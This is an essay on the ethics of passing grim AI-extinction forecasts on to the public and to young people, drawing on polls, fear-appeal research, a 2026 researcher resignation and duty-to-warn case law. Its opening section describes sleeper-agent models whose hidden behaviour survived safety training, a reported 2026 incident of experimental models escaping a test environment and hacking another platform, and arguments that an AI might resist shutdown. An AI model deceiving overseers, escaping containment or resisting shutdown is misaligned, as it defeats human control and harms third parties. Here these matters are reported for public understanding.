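# The ethics of telling the public and young people about grim AI forecasts

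## What the forecasts say and who hears them

A grim AI forecast is a public statement that advanced artificial intelligence may cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Researchers, company executives and campaigners have made such statements for more than a decade, at first mostly to one another. Now that the general public hears them too, anyone who passes one on, whether a researcher, journalist, teacher, parent or recruiter, faces ethical choices about whether to speak at all, how to convey doubt or despair, and what to change when the listener is a child or a student choosing a degree. They first need to know what the forecast claims, because many people have heard that AI might kill everyone but not how a computer program would do it.

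### How a program could end humanity

The usual forecast starts with AI that does AI research. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, an explainer from September 2026, uses OpenAI as its example. OpenAI says it already has an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. It aims next to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If each generation of such systems helps to design a better one, progress could accelerate until it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work.

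Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what their makers and users intend, and the forecasters think this work is behind schedule. Engineers train a modern model and then test how it behaves, rather than writing out its goals line by line. They cannot read what it has learned from its billions of parameters. So a system could become extremely good at pursuing a wrong version of its instructions without being malicious or conscious.

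An experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggests that testing might miss hidden behaviour in a model. Researchers deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and then applied standard safety training. According to Tom's Guide, this did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour, and in the largest models adversarial training (training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour) made the deception harder to detect. The researchers planted the flaw themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often one would arise by accident.

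Another forecast is that people will lose control of AI. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on and has money and computers, so a superhuman one might foresee attempts to shut it down and act first. Tom's Guide cautions that no current system has shown all of these abilities together in real-world use. Some of them did appear in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI platform, without human direction. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site that carried a translation of a CNN story, lists that incident among the events that brought the fear to a mass audience.

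Extinction is the last step in popular accounts and often the least detailed. In these accounts, humans die either because they stand in the system's way or because it uses up what they need to live. According to the CNN story, even insiders who accept the risk do not widely agree on when or how this would happen.

Some grim scenarios don't involve a runaway machine. AI could help a small group make a dangerous pathogen, or let attackers probe vast numbers of computers at once. These would be terrible, but an existential risk is specifically a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Humanity could recover from a catastrophe such as a cyberattack that cut off a continent's electricity for a month. Critics say the whole argument rests on enormous assumptions about what future systems will be able to do, and that it draws attention away from scams, disinformation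 and lost jobs.

Insiders compress all of this into one figure, p(doom), which is a person's own probability that AI will cause such a disaster. They often give it without a date or a definition. For the loss-of-control story it helps to write the figure as a product:

p(doom) = P(S) × P(M given S) × P(L given S and M) × P(E given S, M and L)

A forecast of extinction from AI can be split into four steps: somebody builds superintelligence by a certain date, it is misaligned, humans lose control of it, and extinction follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person thinks superintelligence is very likely to arrive and gives each later step a 50% chance: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. Another doubts that it will arrive but expects the worst if it does: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, which is also about 0.1. Both will say "ten per cent", though they disagree about every step. If they learned for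 certain that superintelligence was coming by that date, the first person's figure would rise to 0.125 and the second's to about 0.5.

"Short timelines" means the belief that AI able to transform society will arrive within a few years, which concerns only the first factor and its date. Someone with short timelines can expect AI to bring mostly cures for diseases, and someone who expects superintelligence in 2070 can still have a very high p(doom).

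### Four things in one sentence

A typical remark about AI, invented here as an example, is "We'll probably all be dead in ten years if nobody stops these companies." It combines a prediction that humans will die out within a decade if AI development carries on, a level of confidence ("probably"), a feeling something like dread, and a demand that somebody stop the companies.

Each of these calls for a different kind of answer. The prediction will turn out true or false, but if somebody stops the companies, we may never learn which. The confidence can be too high or too low even when the prediction comes true, as with a gambler who was "certain" of a horse that happened to win. A feeling may be sincere or faked, but a listener cannot refute it. The demand depends on the prediction, but also on what people would lose from a halt, whether rival countries would halt as well, and how much risk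 one generation may impose on the next. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may want a halt because the stakes are so high, while someone who puts it at 30% may oppose one because they expect a less careful developer to carry on.

Speakers rarely distinguish between the outcome they predict, its date, their degree of confidence and their sincerity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, came fairly close in September 2026, when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe" in the danger, which affirms their sincerity but doesn't make the outcome more probable.

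Asked on 11 September whether extinction concerned him, President Trump said that it did not and that he worried about failing to win at AI. His answer expressed a feeling and a competing priority, but did not address whether Hubinger's prediction was correct. Two days later, Trump made a prediction of his own, saying that the feared events "won't happen". SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) records both remarks.

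A hopeful tone can mislead listeners too. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, has long held that if companies keep racing to make AI more autonomous and more intelligent, humans may lose control and probably die out. In the CNN story, he said he felt more optimistic than he could remember in over 15 years of worrying, because people outside the field had begun to talk about the threat. He might have meant that his mood had improved, that he thought disaster was less likely, or both, but not that he had stopped believing in the danger.

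### From a forum to the mass public

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian research group, published a post on the web forum LessWrong that treated humanity's survival as very unlikely. Most of its readers already knew the argument. A one-sentence statement published in May 2023 reached a much wider audience. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had initiated it, and leading researchers and the heads of major AI companies signed it. It gave no probability, date or mechanism, so people who disagreed about all three could sign.

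Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published the bleakest version in September 2025 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September 2026, people inside the AI companies issued a series of warnings within about a week. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public thread of warnings, and Hubinger gave his figure the next day. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a deliberately slower pace. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed its direction.

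Tom's Guide reported that Coxon's warning drew 164.8 million views within days. One person can account for several views, so the number of readers was smaller, but it was still far more than the 2022 post could have reached. People on a specialist forum had gone looking for the argument, knew its vocabulary and could dispute it in the comments. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN story, opens instead with Molly Kinder, who came across the warnings on social media while walking home from her children's elementary school. Kinder had studied AI's effect on jobs at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, so she knew more than most, but she said she reacted at once as a mother.

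### How many people share the worry

In late October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely it was that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future. Twenty per cent answered "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely", for a total of 53% after rounding. The margin of error was 3.1 points.

The 53% who told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity were answering a question that set no deadline and came after 22 others about AI. The published results have no column for people who weren't sure, although 13% had picked "not sure" one question earlier. In that earlier question, only 47% expected AI's overall effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least 6% of the sample thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but didn't say its overall effect would be mostly negative. Similarly, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and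 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it, so at least 24% must have said both. Many respondents may use "somewhat likely" to mean something closer to "I wouldn't rule it out".

According to the CNN story that circulated in September 2026, 64% of Americans think it somewhat or very likely that AI will become powerful enough to pose a serious threat to humanity's survival. Vesti.bg's version does not name the pollster, so readers cannot use it to check the question's wording. As reported, the claim is weaker than a prediction that AI will destroy humanity, since a serious threat may never materialize. The 53% and 64% figures are therefore not evidence of an 11-point rise in a year.

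These numbers depend heavily on wording. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026 in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. That is about half the Yahoo/YouGov share, from a poll taken seven months later and limited to registered voters. After the September warnings, POLITICO and the research firm Public First offered 2,064 US adults a graded scale. According to the breakdown in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The headline total of 63% falls to 37% without the "moderate" group. Someone whose p(doom) was 5% could honestly have chosen "moderate". The same firm polled five other countries on the same days. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Irtafax, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the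 results, reports that 55% to 65% of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk.

Other pollsters ask how concerned people are, and get even higher figures. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. These answers reveal little about how likely people think extinction is, because someone who gives it a 1% chance can still be very concerned about such a bad outcome.

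Concern has fallen as well as risen. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, and at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. By late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, YouGov's figure was 36%. The later rise differed by political group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the concerned share rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

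People who worry about AI do not necessarily make it a political priority or agree on what to do about it. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. In the POLITICO poll, 48% wanted a pause in AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same week, found that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it. The public may also have a different scenario in mind from the forecasters'. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who are among the people issuing the warnings.

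### Why telling people is a moral problem

People exposed to a danger have a claim to know about it, because they bear the risk and can't vote, organise or plan their lives with it in mind if nobody tells them. The duty to warn, the obligation of those who know of a danger to tell the people exposed to it, rests on that claim. But a warning can also hurt them. In the weeks after the September warnings, parents wrote in online forums that they kept questioning reality and felt guilty for having brought a child into the world. Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia with a three-year-old son, described the thought of extinction as a constant low noise at the back of her mind. This distress is immediate, whereas the danger is uncertain, experts dispute it, and a single listener can do little to avert it. A speaker who keeps quiet spares people the fear but also decides for them that they are better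 off not knowing.

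## What frightening messages do to people

Whether to pass on a frightening forecast depends partly on how fear affects the people who hear it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s, mostly with warnings about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. They call these warnings fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. A grim AI forecast becomes a fear appeal when the speaker wants something done about it, as Dario Amodei did when he called for a slower pace. A bare probability like Evan Hubinger's isn't one, though it may frighten people just as much.

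### From threat to action or denial

Early researchers suspected that very frightening messages could backfire. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarizes several ways that anxious listeners defend themselves, which Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described in 1953. Some avoid thinking about the topic. Others become hostile to the speaker and reject the argument, or they forget the message, lose interest in it and play down the threat.

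In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why the same warning leads one person to act and another to avoid the subject. In the model, listeners first judge how bad the threat would be (severity) and whether it could happen to them (susceptibility). If either answer is reassuring, they pay little further attention. If they feel threatened, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

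People who feel both threatened and able to respond try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated or giving up smoking. People who feel threatened but helpless try to control their fear instead. According to *From Emotion to Expression* (2026), they may deny or avoid the message.

Grim AI forecasts fit the part of Witte's model about threat better than the part about whether a response would work. Extinction is as severe as a threat can be, and it would include the listener. But a tetanus injection protects the person who gets it, whereas a letter to a member of Congress about AI protects nobody unless many other people write too, the government acts, and developers in other countries don't carry on anyway. Listeners can be sure they are able to write the letter and still doubt that it would help. Witte's model predicts that many listeners with this doubt will turn away.

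### How well fear appeals work

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest test of these ideas, pooled 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message and another received a milder one or none. The researchers compared the groups' attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

The overall effect was d = 0.29, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the frightening message scored closer to what it recommended than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was modest and varied a good deal between kinds of message.

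| Messages | d | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| About the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |

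Messages that told people a response works, or that they can manage it, had about twice the effect of those without such a statement. Even without one, messages still had a positive effect on average. This is evidence against the strict version of the theory, under which they should backfire. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24).

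Messages that stressed only a threat's severity changed attitudes and intentions, but had no reliable effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed the listener's own susceptibility did change behaviour. An AI forecaster who gives no date leaves listeners to guess whether the disaster would come in their lifetime, and so whether they are susceptible. The 13 samples about the environment or society are the closest to AI, and the interval for their effect only just excludes zero. The interval for children, also based on only 13 samples, includes zero.

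Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody had identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute over the method, in which Gerjo Kok and colleagues hold that it works only in very rare cases. *Misinformation lingers in memory* reports that Brendan Nyhan and colleagues did find a kind of backfire, in which images of sick children, shown to encourage vaccination, strengthened people's belief in the false link between vaccines and autism.

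Attitudes are also easier to shift than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people were vaccinated against tetanus.

A frightening message that doesn't backfire can still do harm. The meta-analysis measured persuasion, so a message that got someone to stop smoking but kept them awake for a month would count as a success. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they felt, the messages had a much larger effect on fear (d = 1.00) than fear appeals had on attitudes and behaviour overall.

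### Why AI is an especially frightening risk

Some risks frighten people more than you would expect from their probability alone. Soumaya Keynes, a Financial Times columnist, discusses a list of "fright factors" from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A risk feels worse if people can't control it or don't understand it, if it is new, if it could cause a catastrophe, if its results are deadly, or if the harm comes later. She points out that AI meets all of these conditions.

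James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, gave a similar explanation to the New York Times reporters Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity*. He said people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why flying seems more dangerous than driving although it isn't. He described AI as "obviously not understood and not under our perceived control".

Fright factors explain how strongly people fear a technology, but they can't show that the fear is mistaken. Forecasters cite some of the same features, such as being new, uncontrollable or poorly understood, as reasons for their forecasts, since these can affect the odds of disaster as well as the fear. People can check a fear of flying against decades of accident statistics, but no such record exists for superintelligence.

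Keynes also describes two mental shortcuts that can make people more or less worried about AI. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and by how they feel at the time. Someone irritated by the hum of a new data centre next door may find an AI apocalypse more plausible. But the same shortcuts can leave other people unmoved, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face didn't break into most people's email, and nobody remembers a human extinction.

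A speaker who wants to persuade people therefore has little reason to bring up killer robots or describe how people would die. The subject is frightening enough already, and in the health experiments, raising fear above a moderate level did not make messages more persuasive.

### Experiments on AI warnings

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested critics' complaint that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in one style and showed participants five each, about either catastrophe, present harms or benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

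The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. That concern rose slightly in the first study. In the second, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the third study did not reproduce it. In every group in the third study, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

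The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that people should generally presume that claims that one AI worry distracts from another are false. Hoes and Gilardi's result supports him for individual readers. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Newspapers have limited pages and ministries have limited budgets, so extinction could crowd out other topics there even if no reader's concern changes.

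A full evening on the subject can shift opinions much more than reading five headlines once, at least straight afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on AI existential risk, which was followed by a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and people also became more confident in their estimates. Those who already knew the subject well shifted less. But people who go to such a talk are unusual, as their starting figure of 50% suggests, and the survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk. It measured beliefs only on that evening, so it doesn't show how people felt a month later or what they did about it.

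An Oxford master's dissertation came closer to testing Witte's model on AI. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a forum post by its author, summarizes the experiment, which had 1,200 American participants. Fear and the credibility of the message did most to raise people's sense of risk. Support for regulation seemed to depend even more on conveying that regulation would work, the efficacy half of the model. Fear greatly increased support for pausing development, and both hope and fear made people want to read and talk about the subject. This was a student project that measured stated views, but its result on regulation agrees with the larger body of health research.

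The result on credibility suggests that warnings from AI companies may influence only part of the public. SmarterArticles reports that in the POLITICO poll of September 2026, about half of respondents said that AI leaders believed their own warnings.

Some campaigners have concluded that they should hardly mention extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk came last of six themes overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

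The researchers, some of whom work for campaigning organisations, blame people's tendency to avoid reminders of their own death and to underestimate exponential growth, and their difficulty connecting with dangers they have never experienced. The explanation about death is the weakest. It comes from terror management theory, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that the data did not support that theory's predictions about messages that mention death.

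Participants had to choose between messages, so the method can show that a warning about jobs is more compelling than one about extinction, but not that the warning about extinction has no effect. A message that ranked last of 18 could still move thousands of people to write to Congress.

Warnings about current harms and warnings about catastrophe may also work together. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes messages played to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. The sequence that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are small and have no control group, so the result is promising but doesn't establish how the public would respond.

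A vivid message can also raise emotion without achieving much else. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes an experiment in which American parents read personalized letters about climate change, written as if from the future. The researchers reported clear limits to what the letters could achieve, even when parents became more emotionally engaged.

### Signs of distress

In September 2026, news coverage began to connect the warnings with anxiety, especially among young people. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence* (2026) quoted Jacob Coxon's warning that AI "will be smart enough to kill us", then reported that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. Viewers could easily have concluded that such warnings caused the increase.

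The figures come from a Pew Research Center survey reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). Pew asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. The survey ended on 28 June, ten weeks before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings cannot have caused the rise. Earlier forecasts may have contributed, but the pattern doesn't point to them in particular. Concern among young adults jumped to 42% in 2023, which was both the year of the one-sentence statement on extinction and the first year after ChatGPT's release. It then dipped to 39% before climbing again.

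Young people also have other reasons to worry. In the same survey, 73% of under-30s expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) asked 330 Americans of all ages to name their fears about AI, and reduced employment came up 144 times, while AI becoming uncontrollable came up 49 times. Young people are not unusually worried on Pew's measure, since 59% of people over 65 were more concerned than excited. A person can be more concerned than excited and still be calm, so that answer is not a symptom of distress.

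The therapists who spoke to CBS News offer more direct evidence because they see people who are suffering. Jenny and Justin Matthews, a married couple in Minnesota who treat anxiety, said that more of their clients were anxious about AI. Justin Matthews described anticipatory anxiety, in which someone worries so much about an event that hasn't happened that they are no longer present with friends and family. But he attributed much of the anxiety to uncertainty in the job market. The two college students in the same story were worried about over-reliance on AI and the loss of privacy.

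Two therapists' impressions can't show how common such distress is, because their clients had already sought help. They also can't show whether forecasts cause it. Someone who was anxious about money last year may be anxious about AI this year, and the total amount of illness may not have changed. The anxiety could also come first, since anxious people may spend more time reading about disaster.

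A better study would randomly assign consenting adults to read a grim forecast, the same forecast with suggestions for useful action, or an unrelated article about technology. Researchers would use standard questionnaires to measure anxiety, sleep and daily functioning beforehand, the next day and several weeks later. The study would have to be large. If a forecast caused lasting trouble in one reader in a hundred, a group of 500 would contain only about five extra cases, too few to tell reliably from chance, and the group's average would barely move. Researchers would also look separately at people who already had an anxiety disorder.

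Even a large trial would test a single article rather than weeks of alarming posts, and frightening children for a study would be hard to justify. Researchers could also use surveys that were already running when the September warnings appeared, comparing people interviewed just before 8 September with people interviewed just after it. Others have compared suicide rates before and after prominent news coverage in a similar way. A panel that followed the same people for months could then show whether those who saw more of the warnings got worse, and whether they were already getting worse beforehand. The accounts of frightened parents and clients are good reason to take care with a forecast, but without such evidence nobody can say how often forecasts make people ill.

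### Accepting the forecast and changing nothing

Most people who say that AI could destroy humanity carry on as before. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, just over half of respondents thought this likely, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles contrasts such figures with a march of around 300 people through London's King's Cross on 28 February 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI described as the largest AI safety protest so far.

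The Indian Express editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade* explains the response to Coxon as habituation. It says people have lived for decades with nuclear weapons and a warming climate, so AI has to "get in line", and compares them to a smoker who knows the harm and lights up anyway.

The evidence for a general numbness is weaker than it looks. The London march took place six months before the September warnings, so it can't show how people responded to them. Its organisers said that each protest had been larger than the last. SmarterArticles also emphasises that AI was absent from a Gallup survey of American worries in March 2026, but AI wasn't among the 16 categories Gallup asked about. Jain's poll, in which few voters ranked AI among their top issues, is better evidence that people give it low priority.

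Witte's model explains only some of this. People who control their fear by denial should say that the danger is unlikely, but these people tell pollsters that it is real. Some may not believe it in any strong sense, since agreeing with a survey statement commits them to nothing. Keynes suggests that under this much uncertainty, working out what is happening takes so much mental effort that people struggle to update their beliefs, and they also tend to stick with the status quo.

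Others may believe the forecast and have sensibly decided that nothing they could do would change the outcome. Somebody who gives extinction a 10% chance still has rent to pay, and giving up a useful chatbot would not reduce the risk. To an observer, this person looks the same as someone who can't bear to think about the forecast. Researchers could tell them apart by offering half of a group of worried people a specific action with a credible chance of making a difference, and counting how many took it up.

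## Deciding whether to warn the public

Someone who believes a grim forecast and knows it may frighten people has to decide whether to publish it. The best-documented case is that of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which engineers feed it huge amounts of text, images and code.

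### Coxon's thread

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon posted seven messages on X. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself, "gambling with our lives". The third message, which newspapers quoted most, said that AI's own developers sincerely thought it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

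Coxon ended the thread less bleakly. He said he was optimistic about the potential for coordination, according to the translation in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's report *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, and he asked researchers at the companies to call for different conditions. In a television interview afterwards, he said current models posed no risk of extinction because they weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree.

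According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon at first meant only to leave, then concluded that his resignation could be useful. He sought advice from friends and people who work on AI safety, many of whom later spread his message. Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, an Austrian profile, adds that he drafted the thread in advance, revised it several times with a friend and asked about ten people to share it, hoping it would go a little viral. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, which suggests he had agreed on a release time with the paper.

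This planning has no bearing on whether the warning was true, though some critics treated it as evidence of a plot. A person about to tell millions of strangers that they may die ought to draft the message carefully. The planning matters mainly to readers who thought the thread was a spontaneous outburst.

X counted more than 90 million views of Coxon's thread in the first 24 hours and about 171 million in all. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, compares this with about six million for the resignation message of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024. He thinks Coxon's thread spread so far because senior colleagues publicly agreed with it. Forlini (2026), in the Fortune commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, also attributes its spread to the Hugging Face attack and growing worry about data centres and jobs. One case isn't enough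 to tell how much each of these contributed.

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* includes a reply from Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise very capable AI. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

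If Coxon is right, the public hears a calmer account of the risk than the people who decide how much of it to take. Marks supports Coxon's claim about the fear but does not say that anyone hides it. Private remarks aren't necessarily more accurate than public ones, since people also exaggerate among colleagues. Evan Hubinger also agreed with Coxon, but his figure covered the next ten years, while Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, about four years away.

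Marks's wording also left people unsure what he was warning them about. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcome could be similarly bad. A listener might imagine permanent rule by machines, or a collapse that most people survive.

### What Coxon was in a position to know

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. This is a fair objection to Coxon's forecast, since working on pretraining gives a person no special knowledge of how a species might die out. But Coxon was mostly reporting what his colleagues believed, and he could do that accurately without being an expert on extinction himself.

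Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, makes this distinction in his rebuttal, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts Coxon as a witness to the thinking inside the two companies and agrees with him that it shows hubris, but he rejects the forecast. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not simply be unplugged, somebody would still have to explain how they would kill every human. He has never seen a sophisticated answer to that, and he found the relevant part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak.

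Yudkowsky usually answers this demand by saying that you can expect to lose to a far stronger chess player without knowing which moves will beat you. That is reasonable, and it means a missing scenario doesn't refute the forecast. But people know from countless games that strong players beat weak ones, and they know what losing involves. They have no record of superintelligences fighting humans, and losing control of the world isn't the same as everybody dying.

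Marcus's first reaction to the thread had been milder. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling it a "disconcerting (and plausible) firsthand perspective", although he thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon. The site's writer, who distrusts the industry, warned that dismissing such statements as a scare tactic fits critics' assumptions too conveniently.

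### The argument from consent

A company that risks other people's lives needs their agreement, or at least a very good justification, and people can't agree to a risk they haven't heard of. When the staff of a few companies have most of the relevant knowledge, they are the people who can pass it on. Coxon similarly wrote that nobody should launch this gamble from a private company's Slack.

However, knowing about the risk doesn't let anyone opt out of it. A patient who hears about the dangers of an operation can decline it, but a shopkeeper in Peru can't decline a superintelligence that someone builds in California. The public can give or refuse consent only collectively, through elections, laws and treaties. So the argument depends on whether a warning leads to political action.

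There is some evidence that Coxon's thread had an effect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026), demand for meaningful regulation rose enormously after it. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the developers' own admissions and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But paddo points out that Sanders was already drafting the bill. OpenAI's leaders had also voiced alarm a few days before Coxon did, so the response can't be credited to his thread alone.

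The consent argument also assumes that people did not already know. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that nothing Coxon and Hubinger claimed was new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and by late 2025 just over half of Americans were telling YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. But most people could not know how sincerely the people building AI held the same fear. Coxon and the colleagues who backed him provided that information, so the argument gives them better grounds for speaking than it gives someone who only repeats the warning.

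People have different obligations to warn the public about grim AI forecasts. Companies that create a risk have the strongest duty to disclose it, followed by employees who see evidence that outsiders can't. A teacher or podcast host who has read the same articles as everyone else may choose to discuss the forecasts, but has no comparable duty to bring them up.

### The Tarasoff comparison

A well-known legal precedent for a duty to warn comes from the case of Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1969 he told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her.

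Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that if a therapist finds, or by professional standards should find, that a patient is a serious danger to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. That might mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. Psychiatrists objected that they could not reliably predict violence. The court answered that the lives warnings might save justified the risk of giving some unnecessary ones.

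This last point helps people who want to warn about AI, because they need not be certain. The rest of the comparison is weaker. Tarasoff was one identifiable woman facing a specific threat from one man, and she could have stayed away from him if she had known. The therapist also had a professional relationship with the source of the danger. AI company employees have something like that relationship, but most people who share a grim forecast don't.

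Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court considered a threat with no identifiable victim. A county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, but not which one, and he killed one within a day. The court found that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, partly because it doubted that a general warning would make people much safer.

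A grim AI forecast is just as general, so by the law's reasoning nobody would have to issue one. But the judges were thinking of parents who could do little with a warning except keep watching their children as they already did. A warning about AI might protect people if it leads enough voters to press for a law. The better lesson from *Tarasoff* is that a person who knows of a danger should tell whoever can prevent it. For an AI researcher, that often means a regulator or a legislator, and also the public if those officials fail to act.

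### Jonas and the worse prognosis

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas offered a broader reason to speak. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that modern technology could do permanent damage on a scale that earlier ethicists never had to consider. When experts disagree about such a technology's distant effects, he wrote, people should give more weight to the bad prognosis than to the good one.

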